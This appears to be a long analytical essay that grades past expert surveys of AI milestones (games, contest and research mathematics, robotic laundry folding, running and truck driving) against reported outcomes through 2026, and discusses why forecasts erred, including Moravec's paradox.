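| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | 2023 | Not shown |
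| Beat the best Go players after a human's number of games | 2025 | 2034 | Not shown |
| Play a random new game after ten minutes | 2026 | 2028 | Not shown |

For language and coding, the 2016 dates were mostly about right or too late. AI wrote good history essays in the year that one group had named, and answered open-ended questions about four years before both dates. Translation is hard to date exactly, but current models clearly match the required standard in widely spoken languages, which is only that of someone who speaks both languages and has no training as a translator. Reading aloud is less certain, because the recording has to fool an expert listener. The telephone banking task is hard to judge from outside a bank, because the machine must annoy customers no more than human staff do.

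The poker milestone was probably met. Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker, but the milestone required only play good enough to win it, and luck matters enough in poker that no player could guarantee a win.

Whether the Atari task has been met is more debatable. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought it was more likely than not already feasible, because DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in a standard test set. There are hundreds of Atari games, but researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a longer list, so success on them probably carries over to the rest. But the human baseline was a professional tester with about two hours of practice per game, and much higher scores are easy to find online. Levermore and Alexander both marked the task as unmet.

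The Angry Birds forecast is still the worst miss. Players launch birds from a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, and they have to predict how each tower will collapse. Since 2012, researchers have held an annual contest for Angry Birds programs, with the aim of matching or beating the best human players (Renz, *AIBIRDS*). In 2017 humans were still undefeated (TU Dresden, *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*). *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quotes the organisers, who wrote that none of the best programs "comes close to good human players" and that no program using deep learning had reached the semi-finals.

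General models had not solved Angry Birds by 2025 either. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on six physics environments, including 34 levels of Angry Birds, in which the models saw a screenshot and chose an angle and a power for each shot. Even the best models had trouble turning knowledge of physics into precise actions. But nobody had trained these models for the game, and they are now more than a year old. A well-funded lab could probably build a winning program within a year if it chose to, which is all the survey's definition requires.

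The remaining game tasks are similar. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat nearly all human StarCraft players in 2019 but could not reliably beat the champions, and it read data from the game, whereas the survey specified video of the screen. The difficulty in the Go task is its limit of about 50,000 practice games. In 2026 a program called Ataraxos beat a four-time world champion at the board game Stratego by 15 games to one, with four draws, but it had first played 163 million games against itself (Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026)). That is over 3,000 times the Go limit, though its designers were not trying to limit the number of games.

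Language models have made the random-game task look much closer. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* reports that a hobbyist's bot running on GPT-6 Astra repeatedly beat the card game Balatro on its hardest difficulty. But the survey asked for a game picked at random, and Balatro is a well-known game with plenty of written advice.

### Scoring the ten-year forecasts

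The ten-year probabilities that Levermore had to leave out can now be scored. Respondents' probabilities for the 13 language and coding tasks add up to 5.2 expected successes by mid-2026, and the table shows nine successes, counting reading aloud. For the eight game tasks, they add up to 3.9, and the table shows three successes, counting Atari. The Brier score over all 21 tasks is 0.25, the same as for answering 50% every time.

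As in 2022, the score depends on how a few milestones are judged. The median respondent gave AI a 90% chance of reaching the Angry Birds milestone and a 70% chance of reaching the StarCraft one. If both are feasible and no lab has put in the effort, the score improves to 0.19.

### About right in 2022, too slow since

Levermore found the 2016 forecasts about right, while people who check forecasts in 2026 mostly find that AI has moved faster than expected. Both can be true, partly because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the 2022 total. On the straight-line version of the forecasts, the experts expected AI to meet 3.4 of the language and coding tasks by the start of 2022, and Levermore judged that it had met six. They expected it to meet 3.5 of the game tasks, and it had met two. Robots also met fewer tasks than expected, and the overall total was almost exactly right.

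Those errors still nearly cancel out for the respondents who named years. They expected about 13 of the 21 tasks to be done by mid-2026, and the table lists 12 as done. They expected about two too few language and coding tasks and about three too many game tasks. A reader who cares mainly about text and code, where most of AI's economic value has been, can reasonably conclude that the 2016 experts expected progress to be slower than it was.

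The complaint also applies more to later surveys than to the 2016 one. A researcher who said in 2016 that AI would answer open-ended questions in ten years overestimated the wait by four years. One who said five years in the summer of 2022 overestimated it by more than four and a half, which is much harder to excuse because ChatGPT was only months away.

A check after 5.5 years can hardly show that a distant date is too late. The experts gave AI a 50% chance of doing the survey's two mathematics tasks within 35 and 50 years. Levermore scored their 10% forecast for each task at 0.01, as good as the score for the correct forecast on poker. A forecast like that keeps its good score until AI does the task, and then the same 10% scores 0.81.

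## Mathematics: problems solved decades before the expected dates

By the end of 2026, AI had done one of the 2016 survey's two mathematics tasks and largely done the other, about 25 and 33 years before the dates by which researchers had given each a 50% chance of being done. These are the survey's largest misses so far. Researchers did little better on a newer question about famous unsolved problems, although they answered it in 2023 and 2024, when language models were already widely used.

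### What forecasters expected

One of the two mathematics tasks in the 2016 survey was to "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition", a yearly contest for university students in the United States and Canada. Putnam questions have known solutions, but most of the strong students who attempt them can't solve them. The other task was to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", and the AI also had to come up with the theorems. Grace and colleagues combined 45 answers on the Putnam and 31 on publishable theorems. The combined forecasts gave AI a 50% chance of doing the first task by about 2050 and the second by about 2059, later than for any of the other 30 tasks.

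AI Impacts asked about both tasks again in 2022 and 2023. By 2023, respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within ten years, and the year by which they gave it a 50% chance of proving publishable theorems was somewhere between 2033 and 2047. The expected dates for both tasks had moved earlier, unlike those for most of the 2016 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, so researchers had noticed that AI was getting better at mathematics.

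The 2023 survey added a harder task, in which the AI receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to "solve one without more input from humans". The 50% year was about 2050 in 2023 and about 2054 in December 2024. Between those dates, two Google DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students with six problems over two days. This result does not seem to have made the expected date for unsolved problems any earlier.

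The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked an easier question in 2025, because AI only had to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Bazir reports a 20% chance by 2030 in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. A straight line through these two figures rises four percentage points a year and reaches 50% in 2038. Extended backward, it gives only a 4% chance by the end of 2026.

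The best-known forecast about the Olympiad came from a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, and Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely. They looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ, and chose whether an AI built before the contest would win gold by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

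| Milestone | Asked | Forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2016 | 50% by about 2050 | 2025 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2023 | 50% by 2033 at the latest | 2025 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2016 | 50% by about 2059 | Largely, in 2026 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2023 | 50% between 2033 and 2047 | Largely, in 2026 |
| Solve a long-unsolved problem | 2023 | 50% by about 2050 | 2026 |
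| Solve a long-unsolved problem | 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | 2026 |
| Solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem | 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | 2026 |
| Win Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2021–22 | 8% and at least 16% | 2025 |

### Contest mathematics in 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for gold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a "hit" for Yudkowsky. That is generous, since giving something a probability of "at least 16%" is not predicting that it will happen. The result does favour him over Christiano, but only by about two to one, the ratio of their probabilities.

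The Putnam milestone followed within months. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. The best student had scored 90. The model's exact score is open to doubt because solutions had been public for almost a year. But its margin over the best student was large, and a model that wins Olympiad gold on new problems is probably near the top of the Putnam.

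### Unsolved problems in 2026

AI solved its first famous open problem in May 2026. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of such pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that some arrangements contain far more pairs than that, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the change in AI's abilities from the middle of May onwards.

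The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Millennium Prize question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down, with speeds that become infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that a breakdown can occur in finite time, and gave both a written proof and a computer-checkable version in Lean. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. The proof lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, adds that formal verification took another 17 hours.

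On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more problems, in 372 papers by Aaronson's count (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Mathematicians sent their first reactions to the website Proofs and Prompts, which published them as *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). One mathematician, Tim Santens, wrote that he had thought one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".

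Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis is in effect a claim that the number of primes up to any given size stays close to the value given by a known formula. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read, so the mathematician Andrew Sutherland and many others checked it by computer. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

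Before certifying the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis already in Lean's mathematical library, rather than an easier one. The day after the certification, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet understood the proof, though none of the survey questions required anyone to understand it.

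The task on publishable theorems is harder to settle because it requires routine success rather than a single success. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) says that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet in March 2025 that AI would not write papers of top-journal quality on its own by 2030. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

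It is still doubtful whether AI can do the last part of the task, coming up with the theorems. The famous results of 2026 all answered questions that people had asked, and picking a question worth asking takes judgement. A strict reader could therefore consider this milestone unmet for now, but it would have to stay unmet for another 33 years for the date forecast in 2016 to look accurate.

### "Without more input from humans"

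In the ESPAI task on unsolved problems, the AI gets only a list of problems. This seems to exclude help from a person who suggests an approach or redirects the work when it goes wrong. It cannot exclude the use of published mathematics, since no existing system would then qualify, and human mathematicians also depend on earlier work.

On that reading the Riemann proof does not count, because Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His guidance may have been a small part of the total effort, but an expert's choice of approach can save an enormous amount of searching, so one can't dismiss it just because Claude wrote most of the lines.

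The Navier–Stokes proof is a better example, if OpenAI's account is right. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who later proved the Riemann hypothesis, had been working on the same problem and dispute that account. They alleged that OpenAI had used leaked details of their research, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reported. Buckmaster had also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which raised the question of whether his drafts could have ended up in the model's training data. OpenAI denies seeing the work and says that his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

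If the allegation is true, the agents started with a method that came from humans. Mathematicians can spend years finding a method that might work, so the agents would have skipped much of the problem, though they would still have had to carry the method through. Buckmaster himself did not play down what the AI had done. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes him as saying "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion.

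Of the three results, Navier–Stokes probably fits the survey's wording best. The survey named it as an example, and by OpenAI's account a system found the proof without a person supplying the idea. A reader who believes Buckmaster can instead cite the unit distance disproof, which does not depend on his method. It isn't a Millennium Prize problem, but the survey gave those only as examples, and a conjecture that had stood for 80 years is surely long-standing.

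The choice hardly affects the size of the error. The three results came in May, September and November 2026, and the expected date in the 2024 survey was 2054. Even if none of them counted and the first undisputed solution came in 2030, the survey's date would be 24 years too late. Todd notes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years, but the survey question was about when AI would solve a problem, not when a prize would be awarded. The argument about autonomy doesn't matter for LEAP's question, because substantial help from AI is enough.

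### Why forecasters expected a long gap

Most of the error in the 2016 survey came from the date researchers gave for the Putnam, but in 2023 most of it came from the gap they expected between the Putnam and a long-unsolved problem. In 2016 they put the Putnam about 25 years too late and publishable theorems nine years after it. In 2023 their Putnam date was at most eight years too late, but they placed the unsolved problem at least 17 years after the Putnam. The real gap was about one year, so overestimating it accounted for at least 16 of the 24 years by which they missed the unsolved problem.

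There were sensible reasons to expect a gap between AI solving contest problems and solving open ones. People who set contests choose problems that a gifted student can solve in an afternoon with known techniques. Experts have already tried those techniques on open problems without success, and a solution may need a theory that nobody has invented. One mathematician on the LEAP panel made this comparison and added that a Millennium Prize problem can take up an entire career without being solved. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on them.

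Many computer scientists had long held that view. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium Prize problems. They were comfortable saying so because that prospect seemed so remote.

Experience with the models still supported the same conclusion a few months before the unit distance disproof. Early in 2026, Litt said on Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* that he always began work on an open problem by asking models for ideas, and that for deep problems the ideas were "almost always sort of nonsense". He also found it strange that AI had not settled more of the mildly interesting conjectures, though he thought this was perhaps starting to happen. Litt was testing the models regularly and knew the subject far better than most of the people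 surveyed.

Todd also followed the evidence closely, but he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. He now calls this "woefully off" and gives two reasons. He did not expect models to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, as quickly as they did. He also expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having a new insight. The first mistake would have affected his forecast much less without the second, since a model that still failed many FrontierMath problems could have solved an open problem.

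The forecasters probably shared a mistake rather than having bad luck, because nearly all of them were surprised in the same direction. LEAP's median implied a chance even lower than 7% for 2026, and the AI researchers didn't expect the chance to reach 50% until the 2050s. One surprise alone would not prove that 7% was a bad forecast.

### Who expected it sooner

Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted early success. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves some credit for a specific claim that most specialists rejected. But it is limited evidence of his skill as a forecaster, because technology executives make many bold predictions and people remember the ones that come true.

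The Metaculus forecasters who gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030 also came closer than the surveyed AI researchers, as did the LEAP experts. The LEAP experts did better partly because their question was easier and partly because they answered later. They answered after the Olympiad golds of July 2025, and many of those who gave high probabilities cited those results. The AI researchers had answered at least seven months before that contest.

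### Why the gap was short

Mathematics suits the way companies now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that succeeded more likely. This requires a check that is reliable and takes little compute. A computer can compare a numerical answer with the right one, and it can check a proof in Lean even if no person has ever proved the theorem. A model can therefore train on problems that people have not solved, a possibility that forecasters would have missed if they thought AI learns only by imitating human solutions.

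Reliable checks also help with long arguments, where small errors build up. If a model gets each step of a proof right 99.9% of the time, a ten-step proof will almost always be correct, but a 1,000-step proof will be entirely correct only about 37% of the time. If a program finds each bad step as it occurs, the model can repair it, and length becomes much less of an obstacle. Programs can also be much faster than human referees. One of the independent programs that Sutherland ran checked the whole Riemann proof in under 28 minutes, while referees can take years over a difficult paper of ordinary length.

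Lean explains only part of this progress. The models that won Olympiad gold in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language. For Navier–Stokes, the 17 hours of formal verification came after the 88-hour run, which suggests that Lean served more to confirm the proof than to find it. Lean's role in the Riemann proof is clearer, because without it nobody could have known within a day, or perhaps at all, that the argument was right.

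Scale is the third part of the explanation. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours amount to 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, and many of the agents presumably followed hopeless ideas, but only one attempt has to produce a proof. If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, at least one is almost certain to work. A mathematician who asks a model for an idea and gets nonsense, as Litt did, sees a typical attempt, whereas solving an open problem depends on the best of a very large number of attempts and on having a way to identify it.

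This argument is limited because the agents share the same model, which makes their attempts far from independent. If a problem needs an idea that the model cannot produce, 10,000 attempts are no better than one. The sceptics more or less believed that the famous problems needed such ideas.

The results suggest that many open problems did not need an idea of that kind. Roman Sauer, another of the mathematicians whose reactions Proofs and Prompts published, described a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He had used it in a paper with a colleague, and another mathematician had extended the work. Both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", and they also used existing tools in new ways. A person knows a few areas of mathematics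 well, whereas a model trained on most published mathematics can try a tool from one area on a problem in another. Forecasters who asked whether AI could invent a new theory may have been asking for more than the problems required.

The survey task was also easier than it sounds, because the AI had to solve only one problem from a list and could choose which. The relevant date is therefore when the first problem on a long list is solved. A forecaster who instead pictures a typical Millennium Prize problem will give a later date.

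All of this was at least partly visible in December 2024. One of the DeepMind systems that had reached silver-medal standard that summer had learned by attempting proofs in Lean and keeping those that Lean verified. A respondent who knew that and thought about what would happen with much more computing power might have given an earlier date, but few would have had time to do so in such a short survey.

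## The order in which milestones were expected and the order in which they came

The AGI-09 respondents gave reasons for the order in which they expected the milestones, so we can check their reasoning as well as their dates.

### Schoolwork, conversation and science

According to AI Impacts, the survey's organisers noted that, judging by human development, one might expect machines to take much longer to do Nobel-quality science than to pass the Turing test. A child can hold a conversation years before any adult does research worth a Nobel Prize.

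Some respondents expected the opposite, because a machine would have to fake human failings to pass the Turing test. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* quotes one who said that people get bored, wander off a task and care about sexual attraction, none of which helps a scientist. The organisers added that nobody had a compelling reason to pay for the ability to fake these traits. Another respondent thought a machine might pass the third-grade exam first, through "advances in natural language processing, without actually creating an AI as intelligent" as a child.

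The argument about the exam has held up best. In 2019 Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams on a New York science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. It succeeded mainly because language processing had improved. Aristo could do very little else, and could not hold a conversation about the exam.

The milestones came in the order the organisers gave in their remark about human development, at least if short conversations count. Machines passed school exams first, then the five-minute Turing test in 2025, then produced mathematics of the highest rank in 2026. But the last step, which the organisers expected to take "much longer", took about a year. If only an hour-long Turing test counts, science may have come first, because nobody has yet published such a test with a current model.

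The respondents who thought science would be easier were right that a machine benefits from not getting bored. Thousands of agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, which no group of people could do without sleep. But these respondents wrongly assumed that somebody would have to add human mannerisms to a finished intelligence. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, so they learn to imitate boredom, jokes and irrationality with almost no extra work. Companies then have to train them further to reason well enough for science. Hardly anyone in 2009 expected this method, so the mistake is understandable. The organisers concluded that several orders were possible, depending on how AI developed.

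### How close AI has come to Nobel-quality science

If mathematics counts, AI has reached this milestone, since the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs of 2026 are at least as important as most work that wins a Nobel Prize. The case is less clear in the sciences that have a Nobel Prize. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its predictions were of Nobel quality, but people chose the problem and designed the program to solve it.

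A closer match came in February 2025, when Google's "AI co-scientist" took two days to propose an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A group at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same explanation but had not yet published it. However, one of the group's earlier papers contained part of the answer, and they had already done the experiments that confirmed the explanation.

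The need to run experiments is the main obstacle to calling the milestone met in physics, chemistry or medicine. A system can suggest an experiment in seconds, but somebody still has to grow the cells or build the detector. Prize committees also tend to wait a decade or more to see whether a discovery matters. AI could therefore have done Nobel-quality work in 2026 without anyone knowing yet.

### Moravec's paradox

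In the 2016 survey, the largest errors in the expected order involved physical tasks, which the four AGI-09 milestones did not include. Researchers expected machines to fold laundry about 28 years before they matched the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, but machines reached the Putnam milestone first.

Roboticists had known about this pattern for decades. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The idea that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse, became known as Moravec's paradox.

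Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the parts of the brain that do it. These skills feel effortless because people are not aware of the work involved. Abstract thought is, in his words, "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", so people do it badly and find it hard. Older skills should therefore be harder for engineers to copy.

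The rival explanation is that progress is fast where machines have many recorded examples to learn from, or where a program can easily check their attempts and so let them practise. People have written down an enormous amount of text, code and mathematics, but they have hardly ever recorded what their fingers do when they fold a shirt. On this view, the age of a skill does not matter in itself, and a physical task could become easy within a few years of someone collecting the right data.

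Both explanations warrant caution, because the paradox partly depends on which examples people remember. Nobody calls it a paradox that many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, or that many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

### Five physical tasks

The 2016 dates in the table combine both question formats. For 2023, Grace and colleagues plotted the dates without listing them, so the table gives the range that the plotted order implies.

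| Task | 50% year, 2016 survey | 50% year, 2023 survey | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 2022 | 2033 at the latest | Close, but speed not shown |
| Assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, with non-specialised robot hardware | 2024 | 2033 at the latest | Not shown |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 2028 | 2033 at the latest | Probably met 2026 |
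| Do the job of a truck driver better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | Soon after 2033 | Not met |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home from a one-sentence request and the usual information about the house | Not asked | Between 2033 and 2047 | Not shown |

ChatGPT did little to change what researchers expected of robots. Among respondents who named years, the average expected wait for AI to write a bestselling novel fell by about six years between 2022 and 2023. Among the physical tasks, the wait for the 5 km race fell by three and a half years, but the changes for laundry, LEGO and truck driving were too small to distinguish from chance.

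#### Laundry

Cloth is hard for robots to handle because it changes shape whenever they touch it. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) notes that picking up one corner of a T-shirt moves all the rest, that a sleeve may be hidden under another garment, and that the shirt may be inside out. In 2010, a research robot at the University of California, Berkeley, needed almost 25 minutes to fold each towel. A Japanese company offered a folding machine called Laundroid for $16,000 and filed for bankruptcy in 2019, while a rival, FoldiMate, appeared at several trade shows but never reached customers, according to 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026).

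Robots have improved a great deal in the past year. In autumn 2026 the American company Sunday put its wheeled robot, Memo, into 20 homes that were new to it. Over several weeks Memo did 121 folding jobs and handled 1,860 garments without a hardware failure. The company says Memo worked without remote control 99.8% of the time (周, 2026, *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*).

That figure is a limited measure of the robot's ability because it is based on time rather than garments. If a robot took twice as long over each shirt but needed the same amount of help, its share of assisted time would halve. The survey's milestone also requires the speed of a shop worker, and Sunday's figures do not include speed.

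The French company Gobano Robotics published results from an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, described in *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026). Its robot folded white towels with a 99.5% success rate but at 68% of a human worker's pace. That amounts to about 12 hours of human work per shift, so a laundry might well want the machine. The robot still fails the survey's test, and towels are the easiest laundry to fold.

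On the public evidence, the researchers' date of 2022 was therefore at least four years too early, though it may not be wrong by much more. One robot folds most clothes reliably, and another works at two-thirds of human speed. A rich lab could plausibly combine these abilities and increase the speed within a year, which would meet the survey's definition of "feasible". The survey asked only about folding. According to The Conversation, no robot can yet reliably do the whole laundry, which includes carrying the basket, sorting the clothes, running the machine, hanging everything up and ironing it.

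#### LEGO and wiring

The LEGO task is hard because the robot must be able to build any set. In 2025 the company Generalist AI showed robot arms copying structures of a few bricks that a person had just built. LEGO's model of the Titanic has 9,090 pieces, and a robot that placed each one correctly 99.9% of the time would still make about nine mistakes, which it would have to find and repair. It would also have to follow picture instructions and press tiny parts into place without breaking what it had already built. The combined forecast for this task was 2024, but no widely reported demonstration comes close to it.

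Wiring a house requires all of that on a building site. The robot would have to move between rooms, drill through timber, pull cable around corners, connect it safely and cope with departures from the plan. Construction robots already do single steps, such as drilling holes in ceilings from a digital plan. The 2023 respondents expected wiring to come later than the other physical tasks, which seems right so far. They also expected it to come before AI solved a long-unsolved mathematical problem, but AI has solved several of those and robots still cannot wire a house.

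#### The race

The forecast for the 5 km race, unlike those for the other tasks, was about right or slightly too late. In April 2026 a humanoid robot built by Honor, a Chinese phone company, steered itself through a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, compared with the human road record of 12 minutes and 49 seconds. Later that year another robot, Tiangong Ultra, ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record.

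The task only has to be feasible, and a robot that can keep this pace for 21 km can presumably keep it for 5 km, although no robot has raced the best human runners over that distance. Respondents who named years had expected this milestone in 2026.

### Trucks and self-driving cars

Truck driving is the only one of the five milestones that the survey treated as an occupation. The abstract of the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues shortens it to "driving a truck", which is easier than the whole job because truck drivers also inspect their vehicles, secure loads, deal with paperwork and reverse into crowded yards. AI Impacts warned about this kind of shortening, saying that a "math researcher" should come later than "math research" and that the "-er is all-important".

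In 2016, respondents gave the same answer for truck driving under both question formats, which was unusual. Those who named years said ten, and those who gave probabilities said 50% within ten years. By 2023 the expected date had moved to some time after 2033 and was later than the date for retail salespeople. In 2016, respondents had expected machines to replace retail salespeople four years after truck drivers.

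The American company Aurora began driverless truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks the truck's manufacturer asked for a person in the driver's seat, and Aurora put an observer there who did not drive. The company has since added routes, mostly long highways in the southern United States with good weather. The service covers a small part of a truck driver's job on a small part of the road network, so the 2027 date will probably prove too early.

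Public promises about cars were much further off:

- In 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said that one could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience self-driving cars.
- In August 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. In 2022 it gave up on the company that was developing the technology.
- In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis by the following year. Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides came in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

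Brin's prediction was the closest. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In 2025 it gave about 14 million paid rides in a few American cities, and it has continued to expand. In China, Baidu's service reached about 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025. Both services are large enough to show that driverless taxis are possible, but they are still very small. Uber provides more rides in half a day than Waymo did in all of 2025.

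Other predictions had been too pessimistic. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. Six years later, Google's self-driving cars were on Californian roads. Self-driving cars were demonstrated sooner than sceptics expected, but took longer to come into ordinary use than the companies expected.

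Much of that delay came from the difficulty of checking that the systems were safe. A driving system can perform very well on a normal day and still fail when a mattress falls off a lorry, and such events are so rare that a system must drive enormous distances to encounter them all. The research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The surveyed researchers allowed eleven years, which was fairly restrained compared with the executives, who mostly promised results within about five.

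### Which explanation fits better

Progress on laundry and wiring can't show which of the two explanations of Moravec's paradox is right. Both tasks rely on ancient skills of hand and eye, and both have very little recorded data, so either explanation predicts slow progress. The explanations make different predictions about old skills with good data and recent skills without good data, so those cases are more useful for testing them.

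Recognising images was one of the first things neural networks did well, once researchers had a million labelled photographs to train them on. Transcribing speech followed, with recordings and subtitles from the internet as training data. By the evolutionary account, machines should have struggled with seeing and hearing until late, because animals had both skills long before there were people.

Running is another good test. It is far older than folding laundry, yet robots outran the best sprinter while they still folded more slowly than a laundry worker. A simulated robot can practise running millions of times, because a computer models stiff limbs on hard ground quite accurately and can measure speed and falls without help. Cloth is much harder to simulate, and a program cannot as easily judge whether a fold is neat. The Conversation also points out that a runner's track is predictable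 and the finish line does not change shape.

Writing a bestselling novel and choosing which theorems are worth proving are recent skills, at most a few thousand years old, so the evolutionary account suggests that they should be easy for machines. AI has not clearly done either, although it writes fluently and proves very hard theorems that someone else has chosen. Success at either task is slow to check, because a publisher takes months to learn whether a novel sells, and mathematicians can take decades to decide whether a question was a good one.

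Progress on laundry after a company began recording people doing it may be the strongest evidence for the data explanation. Sunday, founded only in 2024, made a glove with sensors for about $200, shaped like the hand of its robot, Memo. Volunteers wore the glove while doing their housework, and the robots then practised on the company's own test rigs. IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Memo folded clothes it had not trained on, in unfamiliar homes, with a success rate of over 99%. The figure is the company's own, and its chief executive complains that the industry's videos seldom show how many attempts failed. The trial in 20 homes that autumn makes the July figure easier to believe.

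Robots still have far less training data than language models. The Open X-Embodiment project has pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. If each lasts half a minute, they add up to about a year of continuous movement. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model.

The data explanation does not easily account for Angry Birds. The game takes little computing power to simulate and gives a score after every shot, so machines should have mastered it quickly, but public results indicate that they have not. Labs have put little effort into it, which may be the whole reason. But if lack of effort is used to explain every task that machines are slow to master, no evidence could count against the data explanation.

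The evolutionary account still helps to explain why the data are missing, because people don't know how they grip a sleeve and so can't describe it. It may also explain why a teenager can learn to fold clothes from a few demonstrations while a robot needs thousands. But the account is wrong that a skill must stay hard for machines because it evolved long ago.

### Ranking eight tasks

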